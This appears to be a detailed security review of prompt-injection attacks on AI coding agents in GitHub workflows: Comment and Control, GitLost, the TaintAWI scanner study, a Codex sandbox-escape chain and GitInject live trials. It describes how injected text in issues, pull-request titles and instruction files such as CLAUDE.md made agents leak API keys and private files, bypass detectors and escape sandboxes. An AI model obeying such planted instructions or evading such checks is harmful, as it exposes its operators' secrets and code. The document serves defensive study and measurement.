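Cline had some permission limits, including the restricted token and the approval rule for production releases, but it had switched off the check on who may trigger the agent. Wang and colleagues found such explicit control over callers in only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions they examined. Khan advised removing the agent's shell and editing tools, not using caches in jobs that hold publishing secrets, and publishing nightly builds under a separate name with separate tokens. Either of the first two measures would have blocked the path to the tokens, and the third would have limited a thief to the nightly builds. Cline has since removed the triage workflow and the caching.

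Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has prevented all workflows that outsiders can trigger on the default branch from saving to the shared cache, though they can still restore files from it. Cline's triage workflow was of this kind, so the change would have stopped the attack at the cache, although an injected agent could still have leaked the model's API key. A week earlier, GitHub (2026) had introduced policies that let organisations restrict who can trigger workflows and through which events. Such a policy also blocks the attack, unless a project deliberately lets outsiders trigger the workflow, as Cline did.

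The last barrier was the npm registry. Its trusted publishing feature accepts releases directly from a project's GitHub workflow, using short-lived credentials, and attaches a signed record of each version's origin. Plate concludes from the package's metadata that Cline had enabled this feature but not disabled the older tokens. Likhith says that every earlier legitimate release had used trusted publishing, but Cline describes the signed records as new in version 2.4.0. Either way, npm still accepted a token that Cline believed it had deleted. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but did not test the exposed token itself, even after the anonymous emailer's warning.

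Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged version 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after publication because the publisher had changed and the record was missing. The version still stayed up without a warning for almost eight hours. StepSecurity also sells a check that blocks code changes introducing any package version less than two days old, which would have blocked this one even if nobody had recognised it as hostile.

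## Comment and Control and GitLost: agents that shipped with guardrails

Cline's maintainers built their own triage workflow and switched off the check on who could start it. Two later disclosures in 2026 concerned agents whose makers had added protections. In April, security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a set of attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In July, Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. In all four demonstrations, credentials or private files leaked publicly despite the guardrails.

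### Three agents that published their own keys

Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in pull requests. Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong then helped Guan try the approach on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which is built on the agent from the PromptPwnd case, and on GitHub Copilot Agent, which takes an issue and opens a pull request with a solution.

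All three agents read text from strangers and could run commands on a machine that held credentials. The name Comment and Control plays on "command and control", the outside server from which intruders usually direct hijacked machines. Guan did not need one because the agents published the credentials on GitHub.

| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What came out | Where it came out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
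| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, and the run log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue, and comments on it | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Body of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | Pull request opened by the agent | $500 |

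Anyone with a GitHub account can usually write in these places in a public repository, but that was not always enough for an attack. GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary pull requests from forks, so the attack on Anthropic's reviewer threatened only projects that had chosen to give those pull requests access to secrets. Copilot started work only when someone at the project assigned the issue to it. That person would have seen a harmless request, because the hostile part of the issue was in text that GitHub does not display.

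Claude and Gemini relied only on the model's training and the instructions in its prompt for protection. GitHub had added three barriers around Copilot that did not depend on the model's judgement. One withheld sensitive variables from the commands the agent ran, another scanned its proposed changes for secrets, and a firewall restricted its network connections. Copilot's leak is the most informative of the three because it shows that barriers outside the model also need testing.

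Guan ran the Claude demonstration in a repository created for it and does not report a theft from a real project. The post also does not give the number of failed attempts for any agent.

### What the vendors paid, changed and left unpublished

The three rewards in Guan's post match those in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), published by The Register. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* calls Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan gives the amount and Google's report number.

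Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company paid the $100 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical. It also told Guan that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic now tells users in the documentation to review only trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

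Anthropic thus leaves users to configure much of the protection themselves. Its advice would help against this attack, because a maintainer can read a pull request's title before approving the run. But the advice limits the product's usefulness, since a project has the most reason to want a security review when the code comes from a stranger. Approval also protects less when the maintainer cannot see all the text the agent will read, as in the Copilot case.

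Anthropic also blocked one command that the demonstration had used. Guan objects that a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete, and that a reviewing agent should have only the tools it needs. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan believes the attack still works in principle but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. A finding from June 2026 supports the objection. Microsoft reported that an agent in the related Claude Code Action could reach the workflow's API key through a file-reading tool. Anthropic responded in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive system files.

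Google accepted the report and added guardrail text to the agent's standing instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools, so an injection that succeeded despite the new text could do as much damage as before.

GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce and that posed no significant risk. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026. It described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

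Lyons reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, and that none answered The Register's questions. Security tools use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of software flaws, to warn people who run an affected version. Guan's post lists the companies' internal report numbers but no CVE number.

Guan objects that some projects have pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and may never learn of the problem. This objection is most persuasive for Anthropic's component, because the company rated the flaw critical and then changed the code, so an advisory could have identified the version to stop using. GitHub runs Copilot Agent on its own infrastructure, so users have no version to update. A warning could still have prompted them to check issues already assigned to Copilot for hidden text, as Guan recommends. A CVE is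 less suited to a model's general tendency to follow injected instructions, which no single release removes.

### GitLost and the private README

GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows in February 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes Noma's test of one such workflow, which started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

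Noma's issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent responded by fetching the README, a project's introductory file, from one public and one private repository and posting both in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma owned the repositories, so the test exposed no real organisation's data. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the issue also targeted a third repository, which had no README to leak.

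An outsider who opens an issue normally cannot assign it, so Levi's claim that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait is true only if someone or something else then assigns it. In Levi's account a GitHub automation assigned the issue, whereas mcp.directory's *GitLost* says that the researchers did. A real attacker would need a maintainer or an automatic rule to assign the issue, or a workflow with a different trigger. Levi says that the attack worked with other triggers too.

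The accounts also disagree about the model. Expert Insights says GitHub Copilot processed the issue, but the configuration that mcp.directory reproduces from Noma's public repository specifies Claude Opus 4.6. The result is therefore weak evidence about Copilot's ability to refuse such requests.

They also disagree about which guardrail failed. Levi attributes the leak to the model, which answered when it should have refused. mcp.directory attributes it to the job that checks the agent's output, and says this job was active during the test. If so, both guardrails failed, since either could have kept the comment from appearing.

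### How GitHub checks what an agent proposes

Agents in these workflows cannot write to the repository, so a separate job applies the changes they propose. In the system that GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes, the agent submits each change as a structured request, such as a request to post a comment with specific text, and maintainers can limit the number of requests of each kind. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) places a gateway between the agent and the separate job to receive the requests and apply the constraints.

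After the agent finishes, GitHub redacts secrets from its output. A detection job then uses a second model to look for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code. By default, this model runs on the same AI engine as the agent. It also receives the workflow's description, which helps it distinguish intended actions from suspicious ones. It returns a yes or no for each threat, and a single yes stops the workflow. The workflow also stops if the check fails, for instance because of a network error.

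The detector returns a verdict rather than a score, so maintainers have no threshold to adjust. They can add instructions to its prompt, such as an exception for a pattern that keeps causing false alarms. They can also choose another model, add conventional scanners or switch the detection job off. GitHub publishes this advice on false positives but gives no false-positive or true-positive rate for the detector. It also gives no figures on how many more attacks the detector would miss after a maintainer adds an exception.

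The three categories fit the GitLost comment poorly. GitHub defines leaked secrets as credentials such as keys, tokens and passwords, and an ordinary README need not contain any. The comment also changed no code, so to block it, the detector would have had to recognise it as the result of an injection. The job that posts comments could not be expected to catch it either because, as mcp.directory points out, the configuration limited the agent to one comment but did not check whether the comment's text came from another repository.

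GitHub also has integrity filtering, which uses the author's relationship to the repository and any vetting an item has had, rather than the item's wording, to decide whether an agent may see it. In *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, GitHub Next, the company's research group, explains that it wanted this in addition to content filters because attackers rephrase their text and maintainers must keep deciding how strictly to filter before false alarms make the system unusable. For public repositories, GitHub sets the default trust level to "approved", the second highest of four.

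Such a filter might have blocked an issue from a real outsider. mcp.directory lists the filter as active in Noma's test, but does not specify how strict the setting was or whether an outsider's account opened the issue. If the account had rights in the repository, the filter could have let through an issue it would have blocked from an outsider. The test would then be better evidence about the model and the output check than about GitHub's full defence against outsiders.

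### Who is responsible for the configuration

Several developers argued on Noma's test issue that GitLost was not a vulnerability in GitHub's product. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, but the researchers had created a separate access token that could read private repositories and had given it to the agent. GitHub confirms that its tools read only the current repository and public ones by default, and that a user must set up additional authentication to include other private repositories. One developer also quoted GitHub's advice to give an agent access to as few repositories as possible.

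mcp.directory accepts that the researchers chose this access, but replies that any proof of concept has to create the condition it is meant to test. What matters for other organisations is how many have given a similar token to an agent that answers public issues. The site guesses that some have, without a count to support it.

In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi attributes the danger to a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which cover the organisation's private repositories, and its inputs, which come from the public. This is compatible with the developers' objection, because the leak required both a user who granted wide access and a product that let the agent share what it found in a reply to a stranger.

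Wiz's findings give some reason not to put all the responsibility on users. Wiz found widespread misconfigurations in real workflows built on AI components, in repositories with a combined total of more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks). But it also found that any outsider could trigger the agent by getting around some non-default settings, so even users who configure a component carefully depend on its maker to enforce those settings.

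GitHub has said little about GitLost, although Noma disclosed the finding to the company first and published with its knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not issued a code fix or added the documentation note Noma proposed, and that it did not respond to The Register. GitLost has no CVE number. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* says that GitHub later updated its documentation, but it does not describe the change, and Kiteworks sells a competing approach to agent security.

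Narrower tokens would prevent this leak whatever the model did. For organisations that need an agent to read several repositories, mcp.directory suggests requiring approval before public replies and raising an alert whenever a job reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. The alert doesn't depend on the wording of the issue, but it would also go off during legitimate work across repositories, so its false-alarm rate would depend on how common that work is.

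### From a demonstration to an error rate

A successful demonstration proves that a guardrail can miss an attack, but it doesn't show how often, because researchers publish the attempt that worked, often after others that failed. Levi says that Noma tested variations repeatedly, but he doesn't say how many. If a guardrail stopped 99% of attempts, a tester who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. A guardrail that stopped only 10% could produce the same published demonstration. These cases also don't provide a false-alarm rate, because the researchers did not report how the guardrails treated a set of harmless issues.

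In Claude Code's auto mode, classifiers replace most requests for the developer's approval. Anthropic has published error rates for the mode's action classifier but not for its injection scan. mbgsec (2026) approves of the decision to prioritise reducing false alarms over reducing misses in the action classifier, but comments that "Security gets no new guarantees".

Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes a later study that compared the action classifier with people. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and planted dangerous commands among those awaiting approval. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026.

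The study is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they have to review many commands. It is weaker evidence about a maintainer who reviews one pull request before letting a workflow run, as Anthropic recommends for its security reviewer. The 89% is a true-positive rate for dangerous commands, whatever their cause. Hyrax gives no false-positive rate from the same study, so the two figures do not show how often the classifier or the testers would have stopped harmless work.

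Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluation of prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. On 26 August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on the same model in the same mode. The main version succeeded in three of five runs. A variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautions that these small samples do not give a general success rate.

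The two results are compatible because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Three successes in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 15% to 95% for that one attack. The evaluation is much larger, but its ten runs per scenario repeat the same attack and add little variety. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks and none worked, up to about 4% of possible attacks could still succeed. Attackers do not choose attacks at random, and they need to find only one that works.

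## TaintAWI: scanning workflow files for injection paths

The Comment and Control and GitLost attacks targeted a few agents, one at a time. A workflow scanner can cover far more projects because it only reads their files. Wang and colleagues built a scanner, TaintAWI, to find agentic workflow injection (AWI), their name for a flaw that lets an outsider's text enter a model's prompt and change what the workflow does. They ran it on 13,392 workflows that call an AI component and checked every alert by hand. They also ran four other tools on the same files, including Aikido's rules for Opengrep, which Aikido had released without error rates.

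### Taint analysis

Taint analysis looks for places where a program uses untrusted input dangerously. Whoever sets up the analysis lists the sources, which are values an outsider can write, and the sinks, which are operations that could do harm if an outsider controlled their input. The tool marks each source as tainted, along with any copy of it or longer text the program builds from it. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the tool raises an alert.

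In script injection, for example, the source is an issue's title and the sink is the shell script the workflow pastes it into. Some paths from source to sink are harmless because the program cleans the value first or doesn't run for people outside the project. TaintAWI mostly looks for restrictions on who can run the workflow, which Wang and colleagues call guards.

The analysis is static, meaning the tool reads the workflow file without running it. It can therefore examine steps that rarely execute, but it also reports some paths that would fail in practice, for instance because a project never set up a secret the workflow needs.

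Ordinary taint tracing can lose the trail at a language model because the model's output may contain no text copied from its input. A summary of an issue may not share a single phrase with the issue, yet the issue's author may have determined what the summary says. TaintAWI treats all of a model's output as tainted whenever its prompt is tainted. This overstates the attacker's control, since models often ignore injected text, but a tool that stops tracing at the prompt misses anything the workflow later does with the output.

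### Two paths through the Codex labelling workflow

Wang and colleagues define two patterns and illustrate both with the workflow that labels new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, untrusted text reaches the prompt of an agent that can use tools. In the Codex workflow, a stranger's issue could make the agent misuse its tools before it returns any labels.

In the prompt-to-script pattern, an attacker influences the model's answer, and a later step uses that answer to make a change. For Codex, a script in a separate job applies the agent's labels. The attacker only has to influence the answer, so the pattern also occurs in workflows where the model has no tools.

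The two paths differ greatly in what an attacker could gain. In an April 2026 copy of the real file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the agent's answer must be a list of text labels, and the script takes the issue number from GitHub, not from the agent. Someone who controlled the answer could do little more than mislabel their own issue. The agent's job is a more serious risk. Its token can only read the repository, but any GitHub user can start the job, and an agent that can run commands may be able to access more on the runner than the token permits.

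OpenAI's documentation for its *codex action* includes an example with a similar division. One job runs the agent on a pull request, and another, which has write permission, posts the agent's final message as a comment. This keeps the write token away from the agent, but the posting job still handles text that a stranger may have influenced.

### From a workflow file to an alert

Before scanning workflows, Wang and colleagues had to work out what each AI component does with its inputs. They collected 1,035 components, nearly all from GitHub's marketplace, and 1,033 had usable description files. They used a language model to extract four properties from each component's files and documentation: whether it runs an agent, a plain model or neither; which inputs enter a prompt; which outputs contain the model's text; and whether it restricts who can call it. Two of the researchers checked a random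 sample of 100 records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They reviewed the most widely used components entirely by hand.

Of the 1,033 components, 160 run an agent, 572 call a plain model and 301 use no language model. The researchers judged that 292 could take part in one of the two patterns. A component that runs an agent qualifies if workflow authors can add text to its prompt, while one that calls a plain model must also produce output that later steps can use.

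TaintAWI then converts each workflow into a graph, G = (V, E_cf, E_df, α). The nodes V include items such as an issue's title, a prompt or a shell command. The control-flow edges E_cf lead from each step to whatever may run after it, and the data-flow edges E_df lead from each value to the places it may reach. The attributes α record details such as the job a node belongs to. In the Codex workflow, a chain of data-flow edges runs from the issue's title to the prompt, from the agent's final message to its job's output, and from there through two variables to the command that edits the issue.

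Every field that an outsider can write starts out tainted, including the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, branch names and commit messages. Taint then spreads by these rules:

- If a value u is tainted and a chain of data-flow edges leads from u to v, then v is tainted.
- If tainted text reaches the prompt of an agent, the tool records a prompt-to-agent path.
- If tainted text reaches any model's prompt, all the outputs of that call become tainted.
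- If a tainted output reaches an operation that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code, the tool records a prompt-to-script path.

Finally, TaintAWI drops the paths that an outsider cannot trigger. It checks the component's list of permitted callers and any conditions in the workflow, such as a requirement that the author be a collaborator. A list that admits everyone does not count as a guard. A prompt instruction to ignore injections does not count either, because the model that has to follow it is the one under attack.

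The listed sources all come from the event that starts the workflow. They do not include an instruction file in a stranger's pull request, which the agent's software may load even if the workflow file doesn't refer to it.

The scan of all 13,392 workflows took 12.3 minutes. This doesn't include the time spent describing the components and reviewing the alerts. On average, the scanner used little more than one of the server's 256 processor cores, so a project could run such a check on every change to its workflows.

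### What the scan found

TaintAWI raised 519 alerts. Wang and colleagues reviewed them manually and judged 496 exploitable and 23 false, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496 flaws, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown flaws, in repositories that had at least one star or one successful workflow run. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report a flaw, so they first asked the maintainers to provide one. They formally reported the other 85. By the time the paper was written, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. Two of the fixed flaws had received CVE numbers.

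According to the paper, the accepted and fixed cases affect 23 repositories with over 130,000 stars in total. More than 75,000 of those stars belong to Codex, although the paper's table lists the Codex case as only acknowledged. Without Codex, the total is about 59,000. Ten of the 23 repositories have fewer than ten stars each, so the maintainers' replies confirm flaws in a few large projects and many tiny ones.

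Issues were the most common source, appearing in 429 of the 496 cases. Prompt-to-script paths appeared in 419 cases and prompt-to-agent paths in 103, and 26 cases contained both.

The number of confirmed cases depended heavily on the component. GitHub's AI Inference appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393 confirmed cases, while Anthropic's Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for only 13. AI Inference does not check who is calling it, whereas Claude Code Action does by default. This contrast supports Wang and colleagues' advice to build such checks into components and switch them on by default. Of 881 workflows with a path from outsider text to a sink, only 56 had an effective guard added by the workflow's author, while 335 had one supplied by the component.

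The count of 13 for Claude may also be low because a scanner can miss workflows in which the agent fetches the issue itself. The other 5,199 workflows are therefore not necessarily safe.

This blind spot also affects Wang and colleagues' advice that maintainers put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent retrieve the text with a restricted command. This may help somewhat, because the agent's software can then mark the text as tool output. But the model still reads what the stranger wrote, and a scanner that looks for issue text in prompts would probably stop raising the alert. Two of the paper's other recommendations, restricting callers and accepting only answers from a fixed list, do not depend on how the text reaches the model.

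### Comparison with four other scanners

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. PIScanner (Prompt Injection Scanner) looks for steps with AI-related keywords and untrusted inputs. Aikido's Opengrep rules mainly match issue fields written directly in a prompt, along with some risky Claude settings. CodeQL and Argus are general taint analysers for GitHub workflows with no built-in support for prompts, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompt inputs.

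| Tool | Alerts | Prompt-to-agent cases covered, of 103 | Prompt-to-script cases covered, of 419 | Alerts matched to a confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIScanner | 2,079 | 78 (76%) | 0 | 3.8% |
| Opengrep rules | 1,658 | 73 (71%) | 0 | 4.4% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 (74%) | 0 | 5.1% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 (64%) | 0 | 7.9% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 (100%) | 419 (100%) | 95.6% |

The other tools found only 13% to 16% of all 496 cases, mostly because none of them traces prompt-to-script paths. The researchers did not add this ability to CodeQL and Argus because it is TaintAWI's main innovation. On prompt-to-agent paths alone, the four tools found 64% to 76% of the confirmed cases, so Aikido's free rules catch a good share of the flaws they are designed to detect.

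The scoring also seems to have been strict, giving a tool credit only for the paths it reported and not for pointing to a vulnerable file. PIScanner covered 78 cases with a prompt-to-agent path, but only 77 cases contain that path alone, so at least one of the 78 must also contain a prompt-to-script path. The paper nevertheless credits PIScanner with no prompt-to-script cases. Under this scoring, some alerts that earned no credit may still have led a maintainer to the right workflow.

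The percentages in the last column are lower limits on the other tools' precision, because the researchers did not review all of those tools' alerts. Still, PIScanner gave maintainers four times as many alerts to read as TaintAWI did, and most of the PIScanner alerts the researchers sampled were false alarms under their threat model.

Wang and colleagues also switched off parts of TaintAWI to find out which ones mattered:

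| Part switched off | Alerts | Confirmed cases still covered, of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 496 |
| Tracing through a model's answer | 117 | 103 |
| Links between steps, jobs and workflows | 102 | 89 |
| Analysis of scripts inside the workflow | 462 | 442 |
| Guard checks | 881 | 496 |

When TaintAWI did not trace through the model's answer, it missed every prompt-to-script case. It still found all 103 prompt-to-agent cases and raised only 14 other alerts, so its ability to trace paths that the other tools cannot is not the only reason it raises few false alarms.

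The guard checks removed 362 alerts. If all of these were harmless, precision without the checks would have been 56%. But TaintAWI checks guards using only the workflow file, and Wiz found that outsiders could get around some of the settings meant to exclude them. TaintAWI would miss a workflow with such a guard, and reviewing its alerts would not reveal the miss.

### How many flaws TaintAWI misses

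TaintAWI had perfect coverage in the comparison because the researchers drew all 496 cases from its own alerts. The trials with parts switched off have the same limitation, so they can show that a part helps find known cases, but not that it causes TaintAWI to miss unknown ones.

To find flaws that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers randomly sampled 100 alerts from each of the other four tools, using only alerts that TaintAWI had not raised. Of these 400 alerts, 13 were genuine flaws, or about 3%. TaintAWI missed them because some component descriptions were incomplete, some dangerous commands were not on the list of sinks, and some scripts were too complicated for its light analysis.

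These figures allow a rough estimate of the true-positive rate. The four tools raised about 6,000 alerts, and their overlap is unknown. If 3% of the alerts that TaintAWI did not share were genuine, it missed between 50 and 190 flaws and caught between 73% and 91% of the total. The range could be wider, because the paper does not break the 13 down by tool. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that all five tools missed, so TaintAWI's true recall remains unknown.

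The corpus may be missing workflows that start an agent directly from a shell command, because the researchers searched for workflows that call a listed component. Use of these components also grows quickly. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found almost six times as many references to the Claude Code Action as this corpus contains, though the two teams searched in different ways.

### What "exploitable" means in the count

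The researchers judged whether each case was exploitable by reading the workflow, without attempting an attack. They were evaluating their own tool, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between reviewers for these 519 decisions. They acknowledge that some reported paths may be hard to exploit because a secret is unavailable or the workflow fails when it runs. Of the 343 previously unknown flaws, 156 did not qualify for priority reporting because their repositories had neither a star nor a successful run on record, so some of those workflows may never have worked.

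Finding a path in a file also does not show that the model would obey injected instructions, and most of the attack routes that Isbarov and colleagues tested in live trials failed. The 95.6% is therefore best understood as the share of alerts that describe a real path open to outsiders (496 of 519), not the share of attacks that would succeed.

Of TaintAWI's 519 alerts, 93 concerned projects that still used an old version of one GitHub starter workflow. That template asked a plain model to summarise each new issue and then pasted the summary into a shell command. An attacker who controlled the summary's wording through an issue could have made the runner execute commands with a token that could write to issues. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary through a variable, the usual remedy for script injection. Because a single judgement about the template decided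 almost a fifth of the alerts, the precision is based on fewer than 519 independent judgements.

Genuine flaws also vary in severity. In an official example for Google's Gemini CLI component, the model returned issue numbers and labels, and a script applied the labels to those issues. The script checked the labels but not the numbers, so an issue containing an injected prompt could have changed the labels on someone else's issue or pull request. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw. It was far less serious than the flaw in GitHub's template, which could have let an attacker run commands.

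The paper's summary of effects does not show how many cases are serious. It lists 391 cases that write to GitHub, 307 that execute shell commands or tools and 81 that change files, and one case can fall into several of these groups. Adding a label counts as writing to GitHub. The paper also does not separate cases where an attacker could choose the command from those where a fixed command receives text the attacker has influenced. Since 79% of the cases involve a plain model call, the effect often depends entirely on what the next script does with the model's answer.

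### The Codex workflow, April to November 2026

Wang and colleagues listed the Codex case as acknowledged in May 2026. The change history that OpenAI had published by early April contains only routine maintenance, such as new labels in the prompt and a condition that stops the workflow from running in forks. The most recent edit, on 17 February, added a label for safety checks. After that edit, the workflow still accepted issues from every user and placed their text in the agent's prompt.

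On 11 November, two researchers at the security company Depi published an attack that began with this workflow. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reports that Depi's own scanning platform had flagged the path, and that customers asked about the alert because they were convinced it was a false positive. Their doubt is understandable if scanners usually raise as many false alarms as the four tools in the comparison did, and it shows how a vulnerability can stay unfixed even after a scanner correctly flags it.

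The chain started with an issue that made the agent run commands. These commands escaped the agent's sandbox, which restricts its access to files, processes and the network, and obtained tokens from the runner. The next stage was to poison the cache, as in the Cline attack, to reach a more privileged build job. From there the attacker would have created a false release and used the project's trusted publishing to put a tampered version of Codex on npm. Unlike the person who published the unauthorised Cline version, the attacker would not have needed a long-lived npm token.

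Worty and Madder write that they gained control of the real package's publishing pipeline. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes narrower evidence. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, but did not demonstrate that it could release a malicious version. Nobody has found an infected copy of the official package.

OpenAI had also apparently changed the workflow since the spring. The April copy contains no sandbox setting, whereas Antipov describes the public configuration as read-only. Depi tested its escape with a looser setting that let the agent write to its working folder, so it is uncertain whether the escape would have worked on OpenAI's workflow. GitHub's June restriction on cache writing was another obstacle, and whether an attacker could still have poisoned the cache depends on the workflow's permissions.

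As in the Cline case, TaintAWI could have flagged the start of this chain but not the rest, because its analysis excludes sandbox escapes as well as cache poisoning. The agent's read-only token and restricted answer could also have made the alert look unimportant.

Depi reported the chain through OpenAI's reward programme and received an initial $1,000; the final assessment was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a plain model call that has no tools for running commands. No CVE number or severity score had appeared, and Codex users did not need to install a fix. The change removes the prompt-to-agent path. If a later job still applies the labels that the model returns, the workflow still matches the prompt-to-script pattern, but an attacker could probably do no more than get their own issue mislabelled.

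## GitInject: attacks run in live pipelines

A workflow scanner can find a path from a stranger's text to an agent, but an attack also has to get past the model, the runner's sandbox, the limits on the token and the firewall. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test all of these together by attacking real GitHub workflows. They ran eleven named attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

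### One run, from new repository to verdict

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository and adds a workflow, some source files and the secrets the workflow needs. It puts the attack text in an issue, a pull request's description or a file, then triggers the event that starts the workflow through GitHub's interface. GitHub starts a real runner, where the agent runs under the same sandbox, token permissions and network rules as in an ordinary project. When the workflow finishes, GitInject records the result and deletes the repository. The researchers paid for the model calls and owned every repository, so the attacks did not affect anyone else's projects.

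For most attacks, a short program determines whether the attack succeeded by checking the repository's actual state, such as whether a token appears in a public comment. The program doesn't use a language model, so injected text cannot make it return a false result by prompt injection.

This method fails when the attack persuades a reviewer to overlook a flaw. The attack has then succeeded if the review lacks a warning, and a simple program cannot reliably detect that in free text. In these cases GitInject uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as a judge and gives it a scoring guide, the review and the surrounding discussion. The discussion may include the injected text, which could also mislead the judge, so the researchers checked every reported verdict by hand. They also ran the reviewer without the attack to check that it normally found the flaw.

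The attacks are designed to steal credentials, suppress a warning in a review, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Isbarov and colleagues tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, many of them on three models, and 15 combinations worked on at least one model. They ran each combination five times per model and got the same outcome every time. The result of 15 out of 23 is not an estimate of how many pipelines are vulnerable, because the researchers chose the attacks and the workflows.

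A stranger can run up a repository owner's model bill without deceiving the agent, and at no cost to themselves. They open a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows, and the owner pays for the model to read it and write a long answer. One such request cost $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. This attack was the only one that worked on Anthropic's claude-opus-4-7. A hundred requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111, a nuisance for most projects.

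### The same instruction in two places

A stranger who opens a pull request can write its description, which the agent reads as a user message. The stranger can also include an instruction file, which has the operator's trust level. The file reaches the agent because review workflows often fetch the merge commit, which is the project's code with the pull request's changes applied. OpenAI's example review workflow does this explicitly.

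Codex then searches the folders for AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory. The version of Anthropic's component that the researchers describe included an instruction for Claude to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

Isbarov and colleagues tested the effect of placement by giving the same instruction at both trust levels. On gemini-3.1-pro-preview, an instruction to reveal the model's API key failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five when it was in the pull request's GEMINI.md file.

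In a further check, the researchers tested two attacks on claude-sonnet-4-5, one to steal a token and one to suppress a warning. Another model wrote ten paraphrases of each attack, and the researchers ran each paraphrase once in CLAUDE.md and once in the description. All 20 runs with CLAUDE.md succeeded, and all 20 with the description failed. This is good evidence that, for this model and workflow, the outcome depended on the instruction's location rather than its exact wording.

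The contrast was less complete across all nine models. The table counts the attacks that worked on each model, excluding the billing attack.

| Model | In a pull request description or issue | In an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
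| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The two columns cover partly different attacks, so their totals are not directly comparable. The attempt to suppress a warning allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers tried it both ways on all nine models. It worked on three models through the description and on seven through the instruction file.

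The two models that resisted the file attacks, claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4, were the newest tested from their companies. But gemini-3.1-pro-preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues do not know whether capability, training or the agent's standing instructions explain the difference, and they decline to infer a trend from two attacks per model. All three companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* now uses claude-sonnet-5 as its example, and the older results do not show how that model would respond.

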